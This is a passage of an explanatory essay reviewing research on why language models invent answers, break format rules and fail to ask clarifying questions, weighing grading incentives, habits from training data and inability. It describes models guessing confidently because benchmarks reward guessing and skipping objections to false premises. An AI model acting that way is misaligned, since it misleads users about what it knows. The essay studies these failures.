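Here p is the share of answers in each group. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. If nine answers agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is zero. The method needs no training on labelled errors, so it can be applied to a new subject without first collecting examples. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that it detects invented answers across a range of tasks.

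They note that the entropy measure is limited because it detects inconsistency rather than error. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), which the measure would flag. When the model counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", its answers were all 2 or 3, so their entropy could be at most log 2, or about 0.69. A model that had learned a common myth might repeat it every time, and its answers would then have an entropy of zero.

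Repeated sampling also gives an outside observer information that the model may not have when it writes a single answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's internal activity. Besides the features for known and unknown names in Gemma, they have found signals for whether a whole question can be answered. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found strong signs that models represent whether a passage contains the answer to a question, even when they invent one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports the same mismatch in reasoning models and proposes a method for making the final answer reflect what the model has detected.

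These signals are less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained detectors to predict errors from a model's internal activity. The detectors worked well on the kind of data they were trained on but failed to generalise across datasets. They conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, not one that works everywhere. Consistent with this, Cavus and colleagues found no overlap between the neurons they selected for biomedical questions and those they selected for general web questions.

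A detector that works only on questions like those it was trained on may be detecting something other than the model's ignorance. For instance, if most of the unknown names in its training data have rare spellings, it could learn to recognise rare spellings. It would then miss the more dangerous case, where the model lacks one particular fact about a famous person.

### Where the evidence points

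The evidence that models guess because guessing is rewarded is strongest for short factual questions. On these, a model's errors can be predicted from how much its answers vary, so it can use that variation to decide when to abstain. When GPT-5-mini was allowed to decline SimpleQA questions, it was right on about 43% of those it answered. When Kalai and colleagues told it always to guess, it was right on about 9% of the additional questions. It had evidently been declining the questions it was least likely to get right, and it stopped when the instructions removed the reason to decline.

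Inability is a more plausible explanation when the model repeats the same mistake or the question is incomplete. Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reveal an error it makes every time, and a model trained on complete problems may never have learned to check whether anything is missing. Even in these cases, the improvement from a system prompt suggests that models have some of the ability but don't use it.

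A signal can also exist without influencing the answer. Moon's small models, for example, barely used the probabilities they were given. Training would have to connect the signal to the decision to answer. RLCR made some progress by rewarding models for accurate confidence, which is one reason to think models can learn this connection. If they can, reward and ability are not entirely separate explanations, because what developers reward partly determines which abilities a model acquires.

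An experiment could separate the possibilities more clearly. Researchers would first ask the model each question many times under neutral instructions and estimate the chance of a right answer from how often the answers agree. They would then ask each question again with the scoring rule in the prompt, raising the penalty for errors while keeping the option to abstain and all other wording the same. They would look at which questions the model declines as well as how many.

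Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on another 40. With a confidence target of 75%, each wrong answer costs 3 points. The model could respond in several ways:

| Response to the stated penalty | Questions declined | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | −52 |
| Declines 40 questions at random | 40 | −31 |
| Declines the 40 it is likely to get wrong | 40 | 36 |

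If the model answers everything when errors are not penalised but declines the right 40 questions when errors are penalised, it had a usable signal and was responding to the reward. If it declines 40 at random, it responds to the penalty but can't use the signal to choose which questions to decline. If it answers everything at every penalty, the penalty doesn't affect its behaviour, and researchers would have to train it on stated penalties to find out whether it can learn to respond to them.

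The tests of stated penalties by Kalai and colleagues and by Moon address parts of this question. A full test would compare a current model's abstentions, question by question, with the signal that it does not know, and would include subjects on which nobody had tuned the model or the detector.

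## Do format rules fail because natural prose is more probable?

Unlike questions about unknown birthdays, format rules don't require a model to recognise its own ignorance, because the prompt states what to do. If a shop asks a model to label a review with only "positive" or "negative" and gets a polite sentence, the model has probably judged the review correctly and could have written the one word. According to the probable-text view, the model writes a sentence because sentences follow requests far more often than bare labels do, much as GPT-4 favoured familiar wording when it decoded ciphers.

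If format rules fail because natural prose is more probable, models that break these rules should mostly do so by writing natural prose. Researchers can test this because a program can check whether an answer obeys a rule such as a word limit.

### How a program scores an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test. Each of its 541 prompts gives a task and one or more rules. There are 25 kinds of rule, such as a minimum length, a ban on commas, or an answer in JSON, a format that software can read. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

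IFEval produces four scores because it counts successes by prompt and by instruction, each under a strict and a loose standard. If a model obeys two of a prompt's three rules, it scores zero at the prompt level and two out of three at the instruction level. The strict standard allows no deviation, while the loose one allows small additions. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, which passes the loose standard but fails the strict one. A gap between the strict and loose scores is therefore a rough sign of how often a model spoils a correct answer by adding a polite phrase.

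Developers still use these scores. The report on the Arabic-centred models *Jais 2* (2026) gives both strict and loose results, and adds its own condition that an answer scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many rules it follows.

### What strict grading predicts

A chatty answer that breaks a rule gets no credit on IFEval, so if the grading view is right, such failures should disappear as developers compete on the test.

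Models have become much better at following instructions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured strict prompt-level accuracy of 95.9% for GPT-5 and 61.6% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. We would expect this improvement if the grading view were right, but it doesn't prove that grading was the cause, because newer models are better at most things.

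High scores could also mean that models have learned the test. Dong and colleagues checked this by adding nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three reword the request, three add a further instruction that doesn't conflict with the original rule, and three change the rule or the task slightly, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants. The last column of the table raises the first column to the tenth power, which is the score expected if a model failed at random, at the same rate on every prompt.

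| Model | Passes original prompt | Passes all ten | All ten, if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

Dong and colleagues stress the fall from the first column to the second, and even GPT-5, the most reliable of their 46 models, fails at least one version in more than a fifth of the groups. But every model in the table did much better than it would have if its failures were random. The failures cluster, so a model tends to follow some rules every time and repeatedly fail others. A general pull towards natural prose would probably spread the failures more evenly.

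Length limits seem to be among the rules that are hard to follow. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B answered 48 prompts with word limits that rose from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Loosening the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. A 600-word essay reads as naturally as a 610-word one, so these failures look like poor control of length, which favours the ability view.

Dong and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts two small Qwen models would follow. The perplexity of the prompt predicted this about as well as chance (0.50 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), and the models' own stated confidence was hardly better. A detector that used the models' internal activity before they began to write did better, at about 0.76. Prompt perplexity measures how familiar the request is, while the probable-text view concerns how familiar the required answer is, so the perplexity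 result doesn't count against that view.

The most effective remedy was to let a model try several times and have a program pick an answer that followed the format rule. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model on a single attempt. Small models are evidently able to follow the rule much more often than they do. On single attempts, the models took the most probable token at every step, so they may have given an answer that broke the rule when a slightly less probable one would have kept it. But repeated attempts would help any model that sometimes fails, whatever the reason.

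Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts steadily raised its score for passing all ten prompts to above 45%, while fine-tuning on a general set of instructions slightly lowered that score. The variants came from the same 541 original prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

### Numbers where the prompt asked for letters

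Replying with only an option's label is about the simplest format there is. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 post-trained open models on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They labelled the options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals, kept the questions and options the same, and told the models to reply with only the label. An answer counted only if it matched the correct label exactly.

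| Labels | Accuracy on MMLU | Valid labels on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.1% | 98.8% |
| Letters | 42.2% | 51.2% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 44.1% |

When the answer labels changed, the models' scores fell largely because they gave something other than a permitted label, not because they had lost subject knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80.6% on MMLU with numbers as labels, 47.5% with letters and 8.4% with Roman numerals.

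Many of the wrong outputs were numbers, whereas we would expect sentences if natural prose were the main alternative to the requested label. When Lim and Lim accepted a number as well as the requested letter or Roman numeral, 13 models gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time, up from 7. "2" is no more fluent than "B", and it isn't obviously more probable, since printed exams usually label their options with letters.

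Lim and Lim trace the bias to pretraining. For five of the models, they also tested the base version, with and without worked examples. Post-training raised average accuracy in nine of these ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five, so the base models already performed unequally across styles. In the 2026 version of their paper, they attribute the bias partly to the way models split text into tokens and choose among them. That makes it more like the letter-counting problem than a preference for fluent prose.

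The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because all the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, the largest answered only 5% of the questions, and exact matching would reject an answer such as "B. Kidney". Some models had no trouble. Qwen2.5-32B scored between 78.7% and 79.9% with all three styles. Successive versions of Mistral 7B improved from 8% to 45% with Roman numerals.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference across the 20 models, but it made a large difference for a few. On about 600 questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave valid Roman numerals 11% of the time without examples and 83% of the time with them. That model could produce the format but usually didn't when given only the instruction.

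In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Accuracy with letter labels fell to 13.9%, well below the 25% expected by chance. They regard this as the clearest proof that models can't follow a simple directive. But a reply that the options were blank would also score zero, and most users would prefer it to a random letter.

### Instructions that go against an assistant's habits

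Models sometimes fail to write prose when a format rule requires it. One prompt in *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullets. A single paragraph is the more natural form here, but a model that breaks the rule typically writes a list.

Example answers written for the imitation stage of post-training are conventionally correct, properly spelled and neatly laid out, with comments in the code. Zhang, Lei and colleagues reversed these conventions to make eight types of instruction, and wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Some require a fixed number of typing errors. Others give ten easy questions and require the model to get exactly five right. Judge models scored the answers and, after adjustment, agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

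The best English scores were 75.7% for o3, 74.7% for o3-mini and 73.7% for GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Doing well on ordinary format rules didn't guarantee a high score on this test. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th here.

The researchers call the problem cognitive inertia and blame the example answers. Their account fits the failures well, but it changes the idea that format rules fail because natural prose is more probable. After imitation training, the more probable text is the house style of assistants, with its headings and bullets, which may be quite unlike ordinary prose. The study includes no base models, so it can't show at which stage the habits arose. The researchers don't claim that people often make such requests, and they compare their questions to those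 in an IQ test, which hardly anyone meets in daily life.

Extra reasoning repaired some of these failures and made one of them worse. The table shows English scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B.

| The instruction requires the model to | Non-reasoning version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the usual layout | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Include deliberate errors in the text | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Answer some questions wrongly on purpose | 21.9% | 58.4% |
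| Write code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Notice that the question is faulty | 34.8% | 5.9% |

In the first three rows, the model has to suppress something it would normally do. Reasoning lets it check its usual answer against the rule before responding, and the large gains suggest that it was already able to follow the rule but fell back on habit. The two versions also differ in training, so reasoning at the time of answering may not account for all of the gains. A cleaner comparison tested one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning switched on or off, and it also scored higher with reasoning on.

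The last row covers questions such as how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other 40. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The reasoning versions of both the 235-billion-parameter model and the related 30-billion-parameter model did worse on these questions than their non-reasoning versions, in English and in Chinese. No other question type shows that pattern. There are only 45 such questions in each language, but the result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduced abstention when a problem lacked information. A four-option answer key can't give credit for an objection, so this failure fits the grading view much better than the unwanted bullet points do.

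Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make models worse at following rules. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually made models more reliable on IFEval's variants, especially GPT-5-mini, but made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, which does no extended reasoning, still beat every other open model they tested.

### Blocking words as the model writes

Developers can also enforce a format with constrained decoding. Before the model generates each token, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the valid tokens so they total 100%. Suppose a model about to label a review gives "This" a probability of 70%, "positive" 20%, "negative" 5% and everything else 5%. If only the two labels are allowed, "positive" rises to 80% and "negative" to 20%, and the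 model can't start its answer with "This".

This would work whatever had caused the chatty sentence, so its success doesn't favour any of the explanations. The quality of the resulting text is more informative. If the model had a good compliant answer that was just less probable than another answer, blocking the other one should produce it. That is true of the review label, but it may not be true of longer outputs, because the program checks only whether a valid ending exists. If the permitted labels were "mostly positive", "mixed" and "negative", a model about to write "mostly negative" could begin with "mostly", and the program would then force it to finish with "positive".

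Published results on fluency vary with the method. In *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), blocking every token that contains the letter "e" cut GPT-2's rule-breaking from 28.2% to zero. Its perplexity on text written without that letter also fell, from 237 to 212, because the blocked tokens never occur in such text and removing them raises the probability of every token that does. The lower perplexity therefore isn't evidence of better writing.

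*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) reports a much larger drop in text quality. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Under a constraint method called DINGO, nearly all of its outputs obeyed the rules, but their perplexity rose from 23.9 to 222.8 and many were incoherent. The paper's own method, used on a different diffusion model, satisfied 92.9% of the rules and produced more predictable text than a constrained GPT-2 did, so the harm a rule does to the text can depend on the method used to enforce it.

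### Examples, preferences and a doubtful trade-off

Instead of blocking outputs that break a rule, developers can train a model to follow it. For *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh had models complete openings such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. To reduce gender stereotypes in descriptions of jobs, each sentence had to contain at least one of ten words for assertiveness, such as "confident", and one of ten for warmth, such as "caring". The prompt never mentioned this rule, so models had to learn it in training or a program had to enforce it.

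| Method | Sentences that obey the rule | Perplexity | Different word pairs, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 750 examples | 99.87% | 67.8 | 100 |
| Preference learning on 750 pairs | 4.51% | 76.8 | 24 |
| Constrained decoding | 100% | 29.5 | 13 |

The figures don't support Mahesh's conclusion that stricter control makes text less fluent. Constrained decoding had perfect compliance and the lowest perplexity of the three methods, and the fine-tuned model's perplexity was close to that of GPT-4o, which wrote its sentences without a rule. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-2 Large both wrote the constrained sentences and supplied the perplexity scores, while the other two methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

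Only two rules under constrained decoding can be compared like for like. GPT-2's perplexity was 20.3 when it needed a word from either list and 29.5 when it needed one from both, so the stricter rule made the text modestly less predictable. The loss of variety is more striking, since the constrained model used only 13 word pairs and repeatedly fell back on familiar phrases like "confident and caring".

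Preference learning failed because a model can learn to rank a better sentence above a worse one and still rarely write it. The training pairs teach the model to rank a sentence with both kinds of word above one without both. Suppose training raises the chance of the better sentence from 0.1% to 1% and leaves the worse one at 0.1%. The model now ranks the pair correctly but still writes the better sentence only once in a hundred attempts. This also matters for RLHF, because raters could have nothing against a format and still fail to teach it.

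One small experiment can't establish Mahesh's broader claim that preference methods in general can't teach rules that combine two requirements, especially since the preference run used a quarter of the fine-tuning run's learning rate. A program that rewards the model for obeying the rule would also avoid the problem, because it scores each answer separately.

### Obeying the rule and losing the content

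A model can also obey a format rule and give a worse answer. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 requests, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", with one of eight bans added, for example on commas, bullet points or the word "the". The models mostly complied, but when Llama 3.1 8B had to avoid commas, its average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

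Judge models compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and scored both for comprehensiveness. Across four post-trained models, the restricted answers scored 14% to 48% lower, depending on the model and the judge. Here the model follows the format rule but gives worse content, whereas the chatty review label has the right content in the wrong form.

To look for the cause, the researchers then tested the same bans on base models. They also had the post-trained models answer freely, then rewrite the answer under the ban. The first two columns of figures show the change in comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two show how much of the unrestricted length remained, for ten requests and two bans.

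| Model | Post-trained | Base | Length kept, one step | Length kept, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | +7.1% | 13% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | −7.5% | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | −11.2% | 52% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | (not available) | (not tested) | (not tested) |

Comparison with the base models suggests that post-training is the main cause of the loss in Qwen and Llama, but more than half of Mistral's loss is already present in its base model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a few answer templates, and that a model gives a minimal reply when a ban disrupts its template. For example, Llama normally opened its answer on gradient descent with a bold heading, but began with a plain sentence under a ban. As in Inverse IFEval, the probable response seems to follow an assistant's template, which raw pretraining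 text doesn't supply.

The rewriting experiment suggests that the models don't simply lack the ability to follow the rules, because they could write long answers without commas or "the" when given text to rewrite. Qwen is a partial exception, since some of its rewrites without commas had four words or fewer. The researchers describe the problem as a planning failure. But the rewriting prompt, unlike the original, also told the models to keep the answer comprehensive, which may explain some of the recovery.

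Their third piece of evidence is a simple statistical model that predicts the length of an answer from the language model's internal state just before it starts writing. The statistical model explained 51% of the variation in length for Mistral, 75% for Llama and 93% for Qwen. For the two base models tested, it did worse than always guessing the average length. The researchers infer that post-trained models settle on a short answer before they start writing.

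This may be true, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. Two thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and those prompts got much shorter answers. A predictor that detected only whether a prompt contained a ban would therefore explain much of the variation in length. It would do best on Qwen, whose answers shrank most, and fail on the base models, whose answers hardly changed in length. A better test would predict length among prompts that all contain the same ban.

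The measured loss also depends on how the answers were judged. All the judges were models, which tend to reward length more than people do, so side-by-side comparison may exaggerate the loss. Scoring each answer in isolation probably understates it. For Llama, the average drop was 3.5% when a judge model scored one answer at a time and 23.4% when the same model compared both answers.

The grading view is relevant here because IFEval and its variants check whether the model followed the rule, not how well it did the task. A 297-token answer without commas therefore earns the same credit as a full one, and developers who train on such scores have no reason to notice the missing content.

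### Does JSON make a model less accurate?

Software often needs answers in JSON or a similar notation, so losing content there would matter more than losing it to a ban on commas. According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, Tam and colleagues first documented such a loss in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), where structured formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 10% to 15%. A format that allows only the final answer could lower accuracy by leaving the model no room to work through the problem, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters after being asked for a number without commentary.

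In *The Format Tax* (2026), Lee and colleagues measured how much performance ten models lost across four formats, and separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of blocking invalid tokens. Asking for the format caused most of the loss. If models struggled because valid JSON is improbable text, blocking invalid tokens should have caused the larger share. The result fits better with the idea that the request changes how a model approaches the task, and it supports letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards.

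Lee and colleagues also found that closed commercial models mostly avoided the loss. GPT-4o-mini's answers, however, became 31% less comprehensive under the word bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suspect that companies have trained their models specifically on structured output, which paying customers need, and that this training doesn't help with rules it didn't cover.

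## Why models answer one reading of an ambiguous request

When a request is ambiguous, the model has to detect the problem without being told, unlike with a format rule. If a traveller asks for the time of the flight to San Jose without saying which San Jose, the time for the one in California is a fluent, accurate answer that may be useless.

### Three kinds of unclear request

A request can have several correct answers, lack a detail the model needs, or rest on a false premise. The best reply depends on which of these applies.

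| Problem | Example | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | Which actor from the film *Heat* won an Academy Award? | List the winners for each film called *Heat*, ask which film, or answer for the 1995 film and say so |
| A missing detail | Write me a CV | Ask about jobs and education, or write a template with the gaps marked |
| A false premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | Explain that she won two, in 1903 and 1911 |

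The *Heat* question comes from *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test built around names that several films, people or other things share. A model can cover every film called *Heat* because there are only a few, but it can't write a CV for every possible career. Asking the user which one they mean works in both cases, but it rarely helps with a false premise, because a user who believes in the third prize has nothing to clarify.

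To correct a false premise, a model has to know the fact that contradicts it and then object. It can know the fact and still not object, as happened with some models in Giskard's tests when the user sounded certain.

### Detecting ambiguity

People often miss ambiguity too. For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min and colleagues asked annotators to look for other readings of questions people had typed into Google. According to Zhang, Knox and Choi's *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), the annotators marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous. For these, they found roughly 2.6 times as many answers as earlier annotators, who had simply answered the questions. In 2023, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind *BIASREDUCER*) studied cases where annotators disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers often traced the disagreement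 to ambiguity in the text, so apparently careless annotation can be a sign that a sentence has two readings.

Small models have done poorly at detecting ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to choose between answering and asking. Its choices matched the AmbigQA labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask reached 59.0%. About 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, so a model that labeled every question ambiguous would have done slightly better than either.

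*Knowing but Not Showing* reported that larger and newer models seem to detect more ambiguity than they act on. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5, which could search a copy of Wikipedia during their test. It found 71% of the correct answers on average for questions without an ambiguous name, but only 48% for questions with one. In both cases, over 90% of the answers it gave were right, so a user who checked them would find few mistakes and might not notice that others were missing.

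The two sets contain different questions, and the ambiguous ones have slightly more answers to find, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. But when Ji and colleagues had GPT-5 first separate the possible meanings of each question, it found 13 percentage points more of the answers to ambiguous questions, with a smaller gain on the others. This step supplied no outside information, which suggests that GPT-5 could already have found some of the readings it left out.

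However, a user's message doesn't always give much warning of a misunderstanding. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from a message alone, whether the user would next follow up, clarify something or correct a misunderstanding. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51. The task is hard partly because the user's next message also depends on the assistant's reply, which neither model saw.

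### How often chat models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), an earlier study also led by Shaikh, compared models with people in identical situations. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a charity donation, and had GPT-3.5 reply in that person's place at each turn. In one lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher checks whether that means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 praises the student's responsibility and moves on.

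Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked in about 3% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did. Overall, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to check or signal understanding through clarifying questions, follow-up questions or acknowledgements such as "I see".

The later study used logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. The claim that models ask for clarification a third as often as people is based on these figures, but they compare assistants with users. In another set of conversations, a person playing the assistant also asked for clarification only 2% of the time.

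The conversations differed more after the assistant replied. Rewordings and corrections made up about 23% of users' turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants. The chatbots gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply can substitute for a clarifying question, since it may cover what the user meant. The tasks differed between the sets of conversations, so these comparisons are rough.

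### Preference training and clarifying questions

To test whether training makes models ask too few questions, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues trained a Mistral model first on example conversations and then on preference pairs. They saved ten versions from each stage and compared when each version asked questions, followed up or gave acknowledgements with when people did. Training on example conversations had no clear effect on how closely the model matched people, but the match got worse for all three behaviours as preference training went on.

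In this experiment, clarifying questions made up 0.5% of turns after imitation and 0.9% after preference training, a difference well within the margins of error. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%. In other models, built on Llama 7B and trained on human preferences, the three behaviours became 7% or 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method. Preference training therefore made the models worse at choosing when to check understanding, but the Mistral model had hardly asked for clarification even before it.

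One possible reason for the decline is that questions appeared less often in the preferred examples used to train the Mistral model (about 14%) than in the rejected ones (18%). But these preferences were synthetic, so they don't show that human raters dislike questions.

Telling a model to ask more questions helped little. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where needed raised its rate of follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. It still often asked at different points from the human supporters, and its few clarifying questions matched theirs slightly less well than chance would predict.

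### Agents that work on a guess

A wrong guess does more damage when a model is working as an agent, because the model may take dozens of actions before the user sees anything. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with a detail missing and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work on average, and Claude halfway through. The researchers classify GPT-5.2 as asking too much, though 52% isn't obviously excessive when every task was missing a detail.

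In a separate experiment, they removed the tool and supplied the missing detail at fixed points. For one set of tasks, the table shows the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the user hadn't made clear what to produce, and a missing input means the user hadn't said which data to use.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
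|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 50% of the way through | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% of the way through | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that asked about the goal halfway through would have gained little from the answer. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their results don't support this for every task. On code repairs with a missing constraint, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they learned the constraint 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never learned it. Some of the figures rest on very few tasks.

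In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing answers hurt performance on larger jobs. They based 100 programming tasks on real commissions from Upwork, a freelancing website, and had agents question a simulated client before writing any code. They also tested two models with no client and, separately, with the full requirements. A task counted as complete only if the software passed every test.

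| Model | No client | After questioning the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the tasks after questioning the client. The first column probably exaggerates how much not asking hurts results in ordinary work. The tests run each program in a fixed way, so an agent without a client could write useful software and still fail because it chose a different file format from the one the tests use.

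The instructions told the agents to ask about such details, so the results show how well models ask when told to, not how often they would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026), which removes or blurs details in short programming tasks, also tells its agents to ask when something is unclear. Asking also doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand the answer. In SWE-Clar, even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the model.

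### Early assumptions in long conversations

Users often explain what they want over several messages, which gives a model more chances to answer too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and Hayashi split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the message about melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

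Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the models received a request in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on maths problems and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, scores dropped by only about 5%, so rewording the request was not the main cause.

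The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution early, and then relied on it too heavily when the user supplied the real details. They could have avoided this without asking questions, either by waiting for the remaining details, which would have arrived anyway, or by starting again once they had the full request. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored when given the complete request at the start.

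Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Few people reveal a task so slowly, but in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages made results much less reliable.

### Rating a question by what happens next

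Raters in ordinary preference training don't see what happens after a reply. A direct answer therefore looks complete, while a clarifying question hasn't yet given the user anything. Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters therefore favour answers that presume one reading, although they didn't test this on human raters. Their proposed remedy is to judge a question by the answers it leads to:

1. Take a request with several known answers and create one simulated user for each answer.
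2. Have each user reply to the model's clarifying question with that answer in mind.
3. Let the model respond to each reply, and score the clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted.
4. Score a direct answer by the share of users it satisfies, and prefer it if there is a tie.

Suppose three users ask the same question about football, but each means a different sport and needs a different answer. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them. A clarifying question can satisfy all three if the model then answers each correctly, but if it gets just one right, the scores are tied and the direct answer wins. This scoring method therefore rewards a clarifying question only when the model can use the reply. It also gives every reading equal weight, including one that hardly anyone would intend.

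Zhang and colleagues trained three small models in this way and let them choose whether to ask. After training, Llama 2 went from asking about 12% of the time to 56%, Llama 3 from about 40% to 57%, and Gemma from about 43% to 61%. Their answers improved by 0.9 to 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

In another comparison, the models always asked a clarifying question, and the researchers varied how they chose the better of two questions during training. Choosing by simulated outcomes gave final scores 4 to 6 points higher than choosing with a reward model trained on single-turn ratings. Single-turn ratings are therefore a poor guide to which question to ask, but the comparison doesn't show that they favour direct answers over questions, because the reward model only compared questions with each other.

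The simulated users may also have made asking look more useful than it is. Each one had access to the correct answer, so its reply could contain clues even though the researchers discarded replies that gave the answer away. This might be why asking also improved scores on questions with only one reading.

### Habit, reward or inability

The simulated-outcome experiment is good evidence that rewards affect how often models ask. It fits the rater-preference view, but also the grading view, because a test with one accepted answer gives no credit for a clarifying question. Requests with hidden context fall outside Kalai and colleagues' definition of an error, but the incentive to answer is the same. A test that scores the finished work, such as SWE-Clar, gives models an incentive to ask.

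Human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model asked for clarification in only 0.5% of turns before preference training. The example conversations it learned to imitate may have taught it not to ask, since the assistant asked any question in only 12% of them. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also point to evidence that base models already tend to carry out instructions, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of people doing so. Both findings support the probable-text view.

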